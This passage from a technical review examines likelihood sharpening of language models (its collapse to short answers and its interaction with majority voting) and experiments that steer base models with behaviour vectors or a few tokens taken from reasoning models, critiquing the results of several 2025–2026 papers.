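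Likelihood did carry some useful information on hard problems. At its best checkpoint, sharpening by training achieved about half the gain of training on the task reward on AIME 2024, and a little more than half on HMMT. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 45.6% to 60.0%, compared with 66.7% for the task reward. But finding the best checkpoint requires problems with known answers, so this version of sharpening still relies on a checker to decide when to stop.

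### The likeliest answers are short

By the end of the run, sharpening by training had badly degraded all three models. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.5% to 19.6% and Llama from 40.9% to 1.9%. Poor optimisation did not cause the decline. When Mittal and colleagues tracked the 4B model, its training reward kept rising while its answers got shorter and its accuracy, after an early rise, dropped sharply.

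Longer traces tend to have lower likelihoods because every token has a probability of at most 1, so adding a token can't raise a trace's likelihood. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a negative correlation between length and log-likelihood on every task in text from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

Raising the likelihoods to a power turns this mild preference into an overwhelming one. In the earlier example, a model's 600-token solutions each have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. If the model also writes a bare guess once in a million attempts, the guess has a weight of (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 10⁻²⁴ at α = 4. If the full solutions are all equally likely, their weights add up to only about 4 × 10⁻⁸³. The true power distribution would then consist almost entirely of the guess, although the original model writes out a full solution 999,999 times in a million. Real solutions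 differ in likelihood, and the most likely ones would narrow the gap, but in this example it is about 58 orders of magnitude.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens introduces a different bias. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) shows that tokens near the end of a response tend to be more probable than those near the beginning, so the average per token favours longer answers. This may partly explain why choosing among traces by average likelihood beat choosing by total likelihood on the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

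To test the length explanation, Mittal and colleagues made every trace run to the maximum length and counted all its tokens, including those after the marker that ends the answer, so stopping early no longer brought an advantage. The tests still graded only the text before the marker. Sharpening then finished at 60.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and at 44.5% with Llama. These scores are far better than the collapsed ones but about six points below what the task reward achieved under the same conditions. Length bias therefore explains the collapse, and the remaining gap reflects the difference between likelihood and correctness.

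The bias remains strong even when the two signals are combined. With α = 4 and β = 0.01, the formula multiplies every correct trace's probability by e¹⁰⁰, yet Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score still collapsed to 19.4%. A bare guess can easily have a log-likelihood advantage of 25 over a full solution, and raising probabilities to the fourth power increases that advantage to 100, enough to cancel the factor. At β = 0.0001, which makes the factor e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the score was 65.6%.

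In a second case, Talwar and colleagues' Power-RLOO training reduced the base model Qwen2.5-7B to very short answers. They argue that sharpening needs a model with a strong prior on answer length, which instruction tuning can supply, and their instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B remained stable. But Mittal and colleagues' 3B models were also instruction-tuned, and training towards the power distribution at α = 4 took them to 19.8% and 9.2%, so instruction tuning gives partial protection at best.

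The samplers avoid this problem because they don't reach their target distribution. Karan and Du's sampler should accept almost every bare guess it proposes, since a short text has few of the z factors that lower a proposal's chance of acceptance. But it proposes one only when the random cut falls near the start of the text and the model then answers at once, which seldom happens with only ten proposals per block. The sampler's traces on MATH500 were slightly longer than ordinary ones, which is a sign that it was far from the power distribution. Beam search probably avoids the problem in a similar way, because a search that keeps only four candidates usually drops an early ending before its advantage shows.

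### Voting after sharpening

A user can also draw several traces and return the most common answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that this can work worse even when each trace is more likely to be correct.

Suppose three traces with probability 0.13 each reach the correct answer by different routes. One wrong trace has probability 0.25, and 36 others, each with a different wrong answer, have probability 0.01 each. The correct answer has 39% of the probability and its strongest rival has 25%, so a large enough vote picks the correct one. With α = 2, the correct answer's share rises to 43%, so a single trace is right more often than before. But the rival's share rises to 54%, so the vote now picks the wrong answer.

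Voting adds up the probabilities of the traces that give the same answer. Sharpening raises each trace's probability to a power before adding the probabilities, so an answer reached by many moderately likely traces can lose to an answer with one very likely trace. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) therefore argues for treating the reasoning as an intermediate computation and adding up the probabilities of all the traces behind each answer before sharpening. In the example, squaring each answer's total instead of each trace's probability would give the correct answer a probability of 70%.

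Yang and colleagues tested the effect with eight traces per problem from each of three recent models, none of them a base model in the sense used here. For the sharpened vote, they reused these traces and weighted each one's vote in proportion to its likelihood raised to the power α − 1. In theory, the result approaches that of voting over samples from the power distribution as the number of traces grows. The tests were BigCodeBench (programming), LiveAoPSBench (olympiad-style mathematics) and PHYSICS (university-level problems). For code, the vote picks the program most similar to the others instead of the most common answer. Scores are percentages.

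| Test | Model | One trace | Plain vote | Sharpened vote, α = 4 | Repaired vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
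| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

The sharpened vote did worse than the plain vote in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. In most of those seven it still beat a single trace, which fits the account above that sharpening made the average trace better but the vote worse. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the share of probability on correct traces rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

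The two largest failures, both with Nemotron, need a further explanation because the sharpened vote scored below a single trace. At α = 4, a trace whose log-likelihood is only 2 higher than another's gets e⁶ (about 400) times the weight, so a vote among eight long traces usually selects the likeliest one. That likelihood is the total, with no correction for length, so length bias may well be responsible for both failures.

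Yang and colleagues distinguish this loss of alternative routes from a second drawback, which is that the same α affects some problems much more than others. If the traces for a problem have similar likelihoods, α = 4 hardly changes their weights, but if the likelihoods are far apart, it puts nearly all the weight on one trace. They show that for α close to 1, the distance between the original and the sharpened distribution grows with the variance of the log-likelihood, which differs from problem to problem.

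The paper's repair replaces likelihood with rank. It orders the eight traces by likelihood and gives higher-ranked traces larger votes, up to three quarters of the way up the ranking, where the votes level off. Upper and lower limits keep any vote from becoming extreme. With the published settings, the top three traces each get about 1.15 votes and the bottom two 0.75. These weights can overturn a majority only when it is very narrow, so the repaired vote is close to a plain vote with a sensible way of breaking ties. It beat the plain vote in five settings, by 0.2 to 1.5 points, tied in one, and lost by at most a point in the other three. The repair avoids the damage mainly by removing most of the sharpening.

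Reweighting eight traces only roughly approximates sampling from the power distribution, and Yang and colleagues' check does not establish how accurate the approximation is. In that check, one weighted run of Power-SMC gave the same answer as eight separate runs on 99.55% of 1,118 questions, but the questions were easy for the model (91% correct), and the check did not involve reweighting ordinary traces.

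Voting over sharpened traces has given mixed results. Mittal and colleagues found that, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a vote over 16 traces scored 71.1% on MATH500 with power sampling and 66.3% without it. With Qwen3-4B, power sampling lowered the vote's score from 37.8% to 34.4% on AIME 2024 and from 12.2% to 5.6% on HMMT. Zenn and Geiping found that voting over Power-SMC traces mostly improved on plain voting on MATH500 but worsened results on GPQA and MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Like sharpening itself, voting after sharpening seems to help when the model's likelier traces tend to be right.

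Yang and colleagues expect search methods to perform worse too, since search needs several viable alternatives to choose from. They did not test search, but Power-SMC's finished traces began in only a handful of ways, which suggests that few alternatives might remain.

### The case for mild sharpening

Much of this is compatible with Karan and Du's claims. They warned against maximising likelihood outright, and their sampler neither shortened the answers nor solved fewer problems over many attempts. Its defenders can also argue that limiting the sampler's compute is a kind of early stopping, which keeps the early gains from sharpening and ends the process long before short answers dominate.

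The best support for this view comes from the critics' own tables. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B towards the power distribution at α = 1.25, without any reward for correct answers, its score rose from 29.5% to 35.2% on AIME 2024 and from 9.4% to 15.3% on HMMT. The HMMT gain was 82% of the gain from the task reward, and the model did not collapse. On AIME 2025 the gain was under a point. However, the safe range of α was narrow. At α = 2, the same model ended below its starting point on all three tests, and Llama fell from 38.2% to 17.6% on MATH500. Adding a task reward at β = 0.0001 kept every model stable at every α.

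The usual setting of α = 4 works in a sampler that runs ten steps per block, but it ruined models that got closer to the distribution that α = 4 defines. The number of steps matters as much as the exponent. Karan and Du tuned both on MATH500, so their method is not wholly independent of a checker.

Talwar and colleagues conclude from Power-RLOO's uneven results that moving a model closer to the power distribution helps only if the model is already reasonably good at the task. On this account, sharpening makes a model more consistent on problems it can often solve, while rewarding correct answers can also help on problems it usually fails.

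Xiao and colleagues try to choose the amount of sharpening for each problem without a checker. Their method draws a batch of traces and tests whether those that agree with the others on the final answer also have higher likelihood. It raises α for the next batch if they do and lowers α if they don't. At the end, it takes a majority vote. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 81.4%, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed α of 4 and 78.5% for GRPO. The comparison is uneven because the published scores for the other two methods come from single traces rather than a vote. A plain majority vote over 16 ordinary answers from the same model scored 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' experiments, so adjusting α may account for only a small part of the gain.

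## Steering a base model with behaviours taken from a reasoning model

Sharpening helps little on problems where the base model's most likely traces are wrong. Steering can add information from outside the base model, in this case from a reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues built their hybrid model to test whether training mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out.

The paper appeared in October 2025, and its main claim changed before it was presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The final version covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models and concludes that the claim holds for models trained by reasoning RL but not for distilled ones.

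### Sorting sentences into behaviours

Researchers had mostly listed reasoning behaviours by reading traces and naming what they saw. Venhoff and colleagues wanted a list that came from the model's activations instead. In the October version, the procedure ran as follows:

1. A reasoning model answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. Its traces contained 430,122 sentences.
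2. For each sentence, a program averaged the activations of all its tokens at one layer, which gave one list of numbers, x, per sentence.
3. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learned a set of directions from which it could approximately rebuild every x.
4. A language model read 100 sentences that used a direction most strongly and 100 random ones from the same group, then wrote a title and a description for the behaviour.

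The network in the third step does two calculations:

z = TopK(W · (x − b)), then x̂ = D · z + c

W turns x into one score for each direction. TopK keeps the three highest scores and sets the others to zero. D holds the directions, so x̂ is a weighted sum of three directions plus a constant c, and training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Interpretability researchers usually give such a network many more directions than x has numbers. Venhoff and colleagues gave it between 5 and 50, although x has 1,536 numbers even in a model with 1.5 billion weights. With so few directions, the network can capture only the largest differences between sentences, so it in effect groups them. The direction with the highest score determines which behaviour a sentence is assigned.

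The number of behaviours and the layer were chosen using a language model's grades of each candidate list. The model graded whether it could tell from a description which sentences belonged, how well each sentence fitted its group, and whether the descriptions differed in meaning. In the October version, the gains diminished between 10 and 20 behaviours. The final version uses 5 to 15.

A language model assigned these grades, and Venhoff and colleagues say that its agreement with human judgment remains to be checked. They had planned to measure how distinct the behaviours were by the angles between their directions, but the directions were nearly parallel in every configuration. Because the angles could not separate good lists from bad ones, they relied on the language model's judgment instead. The final lists still contain some overlap, such as "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation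 Steps", which are separate behaviours for one 7-billion-weight model. Venhoff and colleagues expect that other ways of sorting would have worked about as well, because their argument depends only on such behaviours existing.

The list of behaviours for DeepSeek's distilled Llama model includes "Verifying Intermediate Steps", whose typical sentence is "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?", and others for expressing uncertainty and proposing possibilities. The lists for the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained by reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5 base models, include no such behaviours. They consist of steps found in a textbook solution, such as listing the given data, recalling an equation, substituting values and stating the answer.

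### One vector for each behaviour

The directions in the autoencoder describe how a reasoning model's sentences differ from one another, but they don't necessarily make a base model write such sentences. The researchers therefore trained a separate steering vector in the base model for each behaviour.

Each training example is the beginning of a reasoning model's trace, followed by the next piece of that trace, which shows the behaviour in question. Training adjusts only the vector v, which the program adds to the base model's activations at one layer, to minimise

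loss(v) = − average of log p_base(next token | text so far, activations + v)

over the tokens of the target piece. The loss is low when the steered base model would probably have written what the reasoning model wrote. In the October version, the vector went in about 37% of the way through the network's layers, a depth that earlier work had found effective.

Most of a trace is of little use for training such a vector, because the base model would have written the same words. For the October version, the researchers therefore took the 8,192 sentences that showed a behaviour most strongly and kept the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. In the final version, they train on tokens where the base and reasoning models disagree.

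They also trained one general vector, called the bias vector, on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning traces. It is meant to capture what all these traces have in common, such as writing in the first person.

The first of Venhoff and colleagues' two main findings is that the vectors reach a far lower loss when the behaviours come from a model trained purely by reinforcement learning than when they come from a distilled one. They take this to mean that the base model already has the RL-trained model's behaviours and needs only a push in one direction to show them. The inference is reasonable, but a low final loss may partly reflect a low starting point. RL-trained models often write text to which their base models assign fairly high probability, as Karan and Du saw with GRPO, which leaves the vector less loss to remove. The drop in loss would be better evidence than its final level.

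### Running the two models together

When the hybrid model answers a question, both networks read the same text, and only the base model writes. For each new token:

1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If the predictions are close, the base model writes the token without help.
3. If they disagree, the program passes the reasoning model's activations through the autoencoder and finds the behaviour with the highest score.
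4. The program adds that behaviour's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

Suppose a base model has finished a long multiplication and is about to state the answer, while the reasoning model would check the calculation first. Their predictions diverge, the autoencoder gives its highest score to a checking behaviour, and the steered base model writes something like "Let me check". The base model then does the arithmetic for the check without steering, unless the predictions diverge again.

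The October version also used the reasoning model to choose how the vector was applied. At each steered position, the program tried several strengths for the vector and, in some runs, several lengths of preceding text to apply it to. It kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. Venhoff and colleagues added this rule to keep the text within the range the reasoning model could interpret.

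The hybrid is therefore useful for analysis but has no practical advantage for answering questions. The reasoning model has to run at every token, and letting it write the answer alone would take less computation and be more accurate.

### Results for RL-trained and distilled models

The paper's second main finding is that the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap across the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, but only about 8.5% across the four distilled models. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and their hybrids steered only 5 to 12% of tokens. The abstract gives 11% for distillation, but that figure appears to include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the abstract counts as mixed because its training combined reinforcement learning and distillation. If so, the hybrid for QwQ-32B recovered roughly a fifth of its gap.

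| Reasoning models | Training | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | reinforcement learning only | 76% |
| Four distilled models | imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | about 8.5% |
| QwQ-32B | mixed | about 20%, by inference from the averages |

On two harder sets of mathematics problems, recovery for the 7B and 32B RL-trained models fell to between 50% and 60% of the gap, even though the hybrid used the RL-trained model at every disagreement. Power sampling declined more steeply on hard mathematics. A hybrid has an advantage on such problems because its signal comes from a model that can solve more of them.

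The 76% figure also depends on how the researchers prompted the base models. In the final version, the prompt was a bare question followed by a space for the answer, and the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K. In the October version, the prompt told the same model to explain its reasoning step by step, and it scored 92.6%, which is 23.1 points higher. A reasoning model can't score above 100%, so the gap between it and this base model in the final version is at most 30.5 points, and the 23.1 points are at least 76% of that gap. If the two versions graded answers comparably, one sentence of instruction would have recovered as much of the gap on this test as the average hybrid did across the RL-trained models.

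This makes it harder to say what the hybrid's score measures, though it doesn't weaken the claim that base models can reason. Wang and Zhou found that base models often answer a bare question without any working, and steering at the first disagreement may be enough to change that. Some of the recovered gap may therefore come from getting the model to reason at all, and only the rest from choosing between behaviours along the way. GSM8K is the test most exposed to this problem, so the scores on harder mathematics are a better guide.

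### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, which Venhoff and colleagues posted on 8 October 2025 and revised twice that month, reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap. It drew a single conclusion about training in general, namely that it teaches models when to use abilities they already have. The results by pair, with all scores in percent, were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K: base, hybrid, reasoning | Gap recovered | MATH500: base, hybrid, reasoning | Gap recovered |
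|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8, 80.8, 80.8 | none | 66.2, 68.4, 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8, 63.4, 83.4 | 56% | 27.8, 29.6, 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8, 93.0, 94.2 | 65% | 58.6, 75.4, 86.4 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6, 94.4, 94.8 | 82% | 59.4, 74.6, 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6, 94.8, 96.4 | 58% | 63.4, 84.4, 86.4 | 91% |

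Four of the five reasoning models are distilled. The 91% comes from the fifth, QwQ-32B. The October version described this model as trained directly by reinforcement learning, so its claim about reinforcement learning depended on a single pair of models. The final version classifies QwQ-32B as mixed rather than RL-trained.

Each test had 500 questions, and several of the large percentages represent only a few problems. On GSM8K, the 82% for Qwen2.5-32B is nine problems out of a gap of eleven. The table also gives two MATH500 scores for the same base model under the same prompt, 59.4% and 63.4%, a difference of 20 problems that the method doesn't explain. For the smallest pair on GSM8K, the distilled model did worse than its base model and the hybrid fell by the same amount, so the formula gives 100%, though Venhoff and colleagues reasonably reported 0%.

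On MATH500, four fairly ordinary behaviours accounted for 87% of the QwQ hybrid's steered tokens: stating known equations, presenting conclusions, computing numbers and planning the next step. For the hybrid using the 14B distilled model, 96% fell under restating the problem or remarks such as "Hmm". Neither hybrid worked mainly by making the base model retract mistakes, the behaviour people tend to associate with reasoning models.

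By June 2026 Venhoff and colleagues had revised their abstract to cover five RL-trained and four distilled models, with a sharp contrast between the two groups. The published abstract reclassifies one of the RL-trained models as mixed, leaving four in that group. In October they had suggested that distillation might mainly teach smaller models when to use their strategies, but in the published paper they say instead that it installs new mechanisms.

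Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to reproduce the October result with the smallest pair, the only one the available computers could handle. All the vectors trained without trouble. In a pilot on the first ten GSM8K problems, an automatic parser scored the hybrid below the base model because it rejected answers in an unusual format. Reading the answers by hand showed that both had six correct. The pilot shows that someone else can run the method and that grading can distort its scores. It can't test the main claim, because this is the one pair that showed no gain on GSM8K in the original experiments either. Nasvytis also took the list of behaviours as given, without repeating the sorting step.

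### Taking the hybrid apart

A hybrid could do well because of the general vector, the particular vectors, or their timing. In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled these parts for the pair with the best result, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500. The reasoning model scored 86.4% there.

| Version of the hybrid | MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without steering | 63.4% | – |
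| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector, with random directions in place of the trained vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and trained vectors, with the behaviour chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The paper stresses the lower part of the table. Trained vectors applied without regard to the situation solved only three more problems out of 500 than random directions did, while the same vectors solved another 33 when the right behaviour was applied at the right moment. This is good evidence that timing matters, because it is difficult to see how the vectors could have helped so much more in the full hybrid if they only made the text generally more careful.

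In the upper part of the table, the bias vector alone recovered 58% of the gap without any decision about when to do anything, which supports a less interesting explanation for most of the gain. To see what the vector changed, the researchers had a language model compare 500 pairs of answers with and without it. The unsteered base model tended to write a terse numbered list and go straight to the formulas. With the bias vector, it restated the problem, explained its plan, recalled theorems and verified intermediate results. Venhoff and colleagues classify these changes as style and structure, not reasoning mechanisms. But their own lists of reasoning behaviours include verifying results, and the model is still doing that even if the cause is a tutor-like writing style.

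On this pair, about 13 of the 21 points came from a constant push towards a certain kind of answer, and nearly 8 from choosing behaviours as the trace went along. The first part resembles the effect of the two-token openings that Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested. The hybrid adds the second part to the evidence, but that result comes from one pair on one test.

### How much the reasoning model contributes

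The vectors are trained on the reasoning model's next tokens, and the reasoning model determines where they apply at run time. The hybrid's solutions might therefore come from the reasoning model, with the base model doing little more than writing them out. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse for this. The hybrid leaves about 90% of tokens unsteered and has at most 15 vectors, which they think hold too little information to specify the right words on hundreds of different problems.

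The argument works for the vectors themselves, since a fixed direction can't contain the answer to a question the researchers hadn't seen when they trained it, but it works less well for the sequence of choices. In the October version's QwQ hybrid, the program steered about 98 tokens per MATH500 problem. At each one, the reasoning model's signals selected one of ten behaviours and one of six strengths. A choice among sixty combinations can carry up to 5.9 bits, so the choices could carry up to about 580 bits per problem, whereas specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits. This is an upper limit, since many of the combinations must have led to the same token. Counting vectors and steered tokens does not rule out answers leaking through the choices, though nobody has shown that they did.

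The rule for choosing strengths may itself account for some of the hybrid's gains. For the three smaller base models, the researchers ran the hybrid once with six candidate settings per steered token and again with fifty. Using fifty settings raised the score in all six comparisons, by 3.4 to 8.8 points, and with only six the hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model in four of them. The wider range included gentler strengths, which may work better. It also gave the reasoning model more candidates to choose from, and a strong model that picks among a weak model's candidate tokens can improve the text even if the vectors have no meaningful effect. A control that kept the selection rule but left out the steering would have separated these two explanations.

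In every pair, the most common steering strength was the weakest available, 0.1 where the range began at 0.1 and 0.5 where it began at 0.5. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that gentle interventions often work best. Another possibility is that several strengths often produced the same token and the program recorded the first of those strengths. In that case, steering would have changed a smaller share of tokens than the published figure.

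Other researchers tested how much a few tokens from a reasoning model can do. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, dropped the vectors and let the reasoning model write single tokens itself. Their program measures disagreement at each position as

s = − Σ p_base(y) · log p_reasoning(y)

summed over all possible next tokens y. The score is high when the base model leans towards tokens that the reasoning model considers very unlikely. If s exceeds both a fixed threshold and a multiple of its average over the previous 64 tokens, the reasoning model writes one token, and the base model then takes over again. The researchers set the threshold on 500 training problems from GSM8K and kept it for all the tests.

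The main experiment used a very small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, guided by the much larger reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Who writes the trace | Tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with the 8B model at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Base model, with the 8B model at the start only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
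| Base model, with the 8B model at disagreements | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model, with the 8B model at disagreements | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B reasoning model alone | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B reasoning model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Having the larger model write 4% of the tokens at well-chosen positions helped more than having it write 25% at random positions. The two models' disagreement was concentrated in a small share of the tokens, mostly in the first fifth of the trace and where the base model was unsure. Shen and colleagues used a keyword list to sort recognisable tokens into planning words, such as "let", "but" and "check", and execution tokens, such as numbers and operators. Planning words made up 1.9% of those tokens in the base model's own traces and 33.3% of the tokens that the larger model wrote.

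In one example, a football team scores, in the second half, a quarter of the other team's goals. The base model took a quarter of the other team's first-half goals, got a total of 13.5, and then kept repeating the same solution. In the guided trace, the larger model wrote a few words such as "Hmm", "But" and "Wait". The text then returned to the ambiguous clause and arrived at the correct total of 16. The base model did nearly all the arithmetic in this trace.

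These results support Venhoff and colleagues' main point that a base model can carry out much of a solution once something else makes a few of its decisions. They also undermine the reply about sparsity, because a model that supplies few of the tokens can still contribute a lot. With 13% of its tokens from the 8B model, the small model beat the reasoning model of its own size and closed 157% of the Pass@8 gap. Eliciting what the small model can already do doesn't explain why it would overtake its trained version, so the extra ability came from the larger model.

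Steering gives the base model less outside help than the token experiment does, because Venhoff and colleagues' reasoning model writes none of the text and the two models in each pair are the same size. The hybrid's results are therefore stronger evidence about the base model, but how much stronger depends on the selection rule, which nobody has tested separately.

### Is the difference really about the training method?

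Venhoff and colleagues attribute the contrast between 76% and about 10% to the training method. They think reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while distillation adds mechanisms the base model lacks. There is good reason to expect something like this, because an RL-trained model learns from its own traces, while a distilled model learns from another model's.

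The Open-Reasoner-Zero models and DeepSeek's distilled models also write different kinds of text. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from seven families on six benchmarks and found three behaviours that were more common in the reasoning models. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the others'. The ranges were 22–52% and 4–18% for testing hypotheses, and 25–85% and 4–28% for admitting uncertainty. Planning was about equally common in both groups. All three behaviours appear in some form in the lists for the distilled models, but none has an entry in the lists for the 1.5B and 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero models.

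The RL-trained models on which steering worked best therefore write solutions that look like ordinary worked answers, which are common in a base model's training data. Steering may fail on the distilled models because their style, whichever algorithm produced it, is far from anything the base model readily writes. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, acquired that style largely through reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B is weak evidence for the same explanation. Reinforcement learning played a large part in its training, but it writes R1-like text, with phrases such as "Alternatively, maybe the question is", and its gap recovered seems to be closer to the distilled models' than to the others'. Since its training was mixed, its result fits either explanation.

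One could distinguish between the explanations by training a base model with reinforcement learning, then distilling the trained model's traces into a fresh copy of the same base. Steering should fail on the copy if distillation itself installs new mechanisms, but work about equally well on both models if the style of the text is what matters. The paper's nine pairs don't include this comparison.

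Even where these vectors did not work, the base model may still have the mechanism, because adding a single direction at one layer is a limited tool. Ward, Lin and colleagues found that a backtracking direction computed from a base model's activations makes the reasoning model backtrack but leaves the base model unaffected, so a base model can represent something that a vector doesn't bring out.

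The results for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version depend heavily on the method. In the final paper, steering recovered none of the performance gap between them, which by Venhoff and colleagues' reasoning means that distillation gave the model mechanisms the base model lacked. Shen and colleagues applied their token method to the same two models. When the distilled model wrote about 20% of the tokens, the mixed trace recovered about 91% of the Pass@8 gap. The base model could evidently write the rest of a successful trace in the distilled model's manner. It therefore seems more likely that the base model needs help with certain decisions than that it can't carry out the steps.

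One token in five is a lot of text in a trace of several thousand tokens, enough to contain whole steps that the base model could not have produced. Pass@8 is also more lenient than accuracy. In the Qwen3-0.6B experiment, 4% of tokens closed 91% of the Pass@8 gap but only 53% of the accuracy gap. Still, if distillation had replaced the way the model reasons throughout, a base model writing most of the words should have done much worse. The evidence supports the claim that this kind of steering fails on distilled models, but not yet the claim that what they learned was new.

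## Single steering directions and small vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The hybrid model runs a reasoning model alongside the base model to determine when and how to steer it. A simpler experiment adds one fixed direction to the base model's activations throughout generation, without a second model. Researchers either compute this direction from recorded activations, with no training, or train it with reinforcement learning while keeping the original weights frozen. So far, only trained directions have brought base models close to the scores of models trained with reasoning RL.

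### Directions computed from averages

The usual way to get a direction without training is the difference of means. Researchers collect text in which a model shows some behaviour, average its activations h at one layer over that text, and subtract the average over a comparison set:

v = (average of h where the behaviour occurs) − (average of h over the comparison text)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If activations averaged (3, 1) in sentences that express doubt and (1, 1) over all sentences, the difference v would be (2, 0). Subtracting removes what the two averages share and keeps every difference between them, including accidental ones.

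Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this to three of DeepSeek's distilled models, a few months before the first hybrid paper. The models answered 500 tasks in ten categories, from spatial puzzles to causal reasoning, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviour in each part of the traces. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the token just before a labelled passage and up to ten tokens of the passage, so the average included the point where the model turns to the behaviour. They used the whole collection of traces as the comparison set.

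This gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much adding a vector would change the next-token predictions. For the distilled Llama model, this method picked layer 12 of 32. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and testing of examples more frequent in all three models, and subtracting them made these behaviours less frequent. The experiment counted behaviours but did not grade answers. It also steered only distilled models, which already behave this way, so it does not show whether a base model has these behaviours.

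### A backtracking direction that does nothing to the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied that question for backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the traces backtracked. They then ran both models on these traces, recorded the activations at layer 10, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each model.

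The activations came from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking passage, a window that usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence. This window gave a more effective vector than the passage itself. Activations recorded before the word "Wait" also can't simply reflect that word.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and random directions in a space this large would score close to 0. To measure backtracking under steering, the researchers counted how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared. The base model's vector raised the count in the distilled model about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model.

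The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. Adding the average activation, scaling up the existing activations, or adding vectors for deduction or for restating the problem had much weaker effects on the distilled model. Random noise made "Wait" somewhat more common, which Ward, Lin and colleagues do not explain. The vector from the base model does not point towards the output directions for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do, but they steer less well.

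The base model may have such a direction because it was reading text in which a reversal was about to come, and representing the signs of a reversal helps a network predict such text. The distilled model's later layers turn this signal into a reversal, but the base model's don't. Fine-tuning seems to have left the representation roughly unchanged but altered how the later layers use it, which is why the researchers call this repurposing.

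This limits what we can conclude from steering. Adding a vector strengthens a signal, which helps only if the rest of the network already converts that signal into the behaviour. When that conversion is missing, as it appears to be here, a stronger signal has no effect. The result falls between reweighting and new learning, because the signal already existed but its connection to the behaviour is new.

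There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. It comes from one pair of models, and the reasoning model is distilled, a type on which the hybrid also mostly failed. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss cases where the base model changed course in other words. The direction is also present throughout the traces, including many places where no backtracking follows, so it is probably one of several signals that matter. Ward, Lin and colleagues tested whether the direction represents something like uncertainty and got no clear answer.

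Not all directions still work as well after fine-tuning. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controls cognitive biases, such as base-rate neglect, in an instruction-tuned model, but it did not transfer cleanly to the model's reasoning-distilled counterpart.
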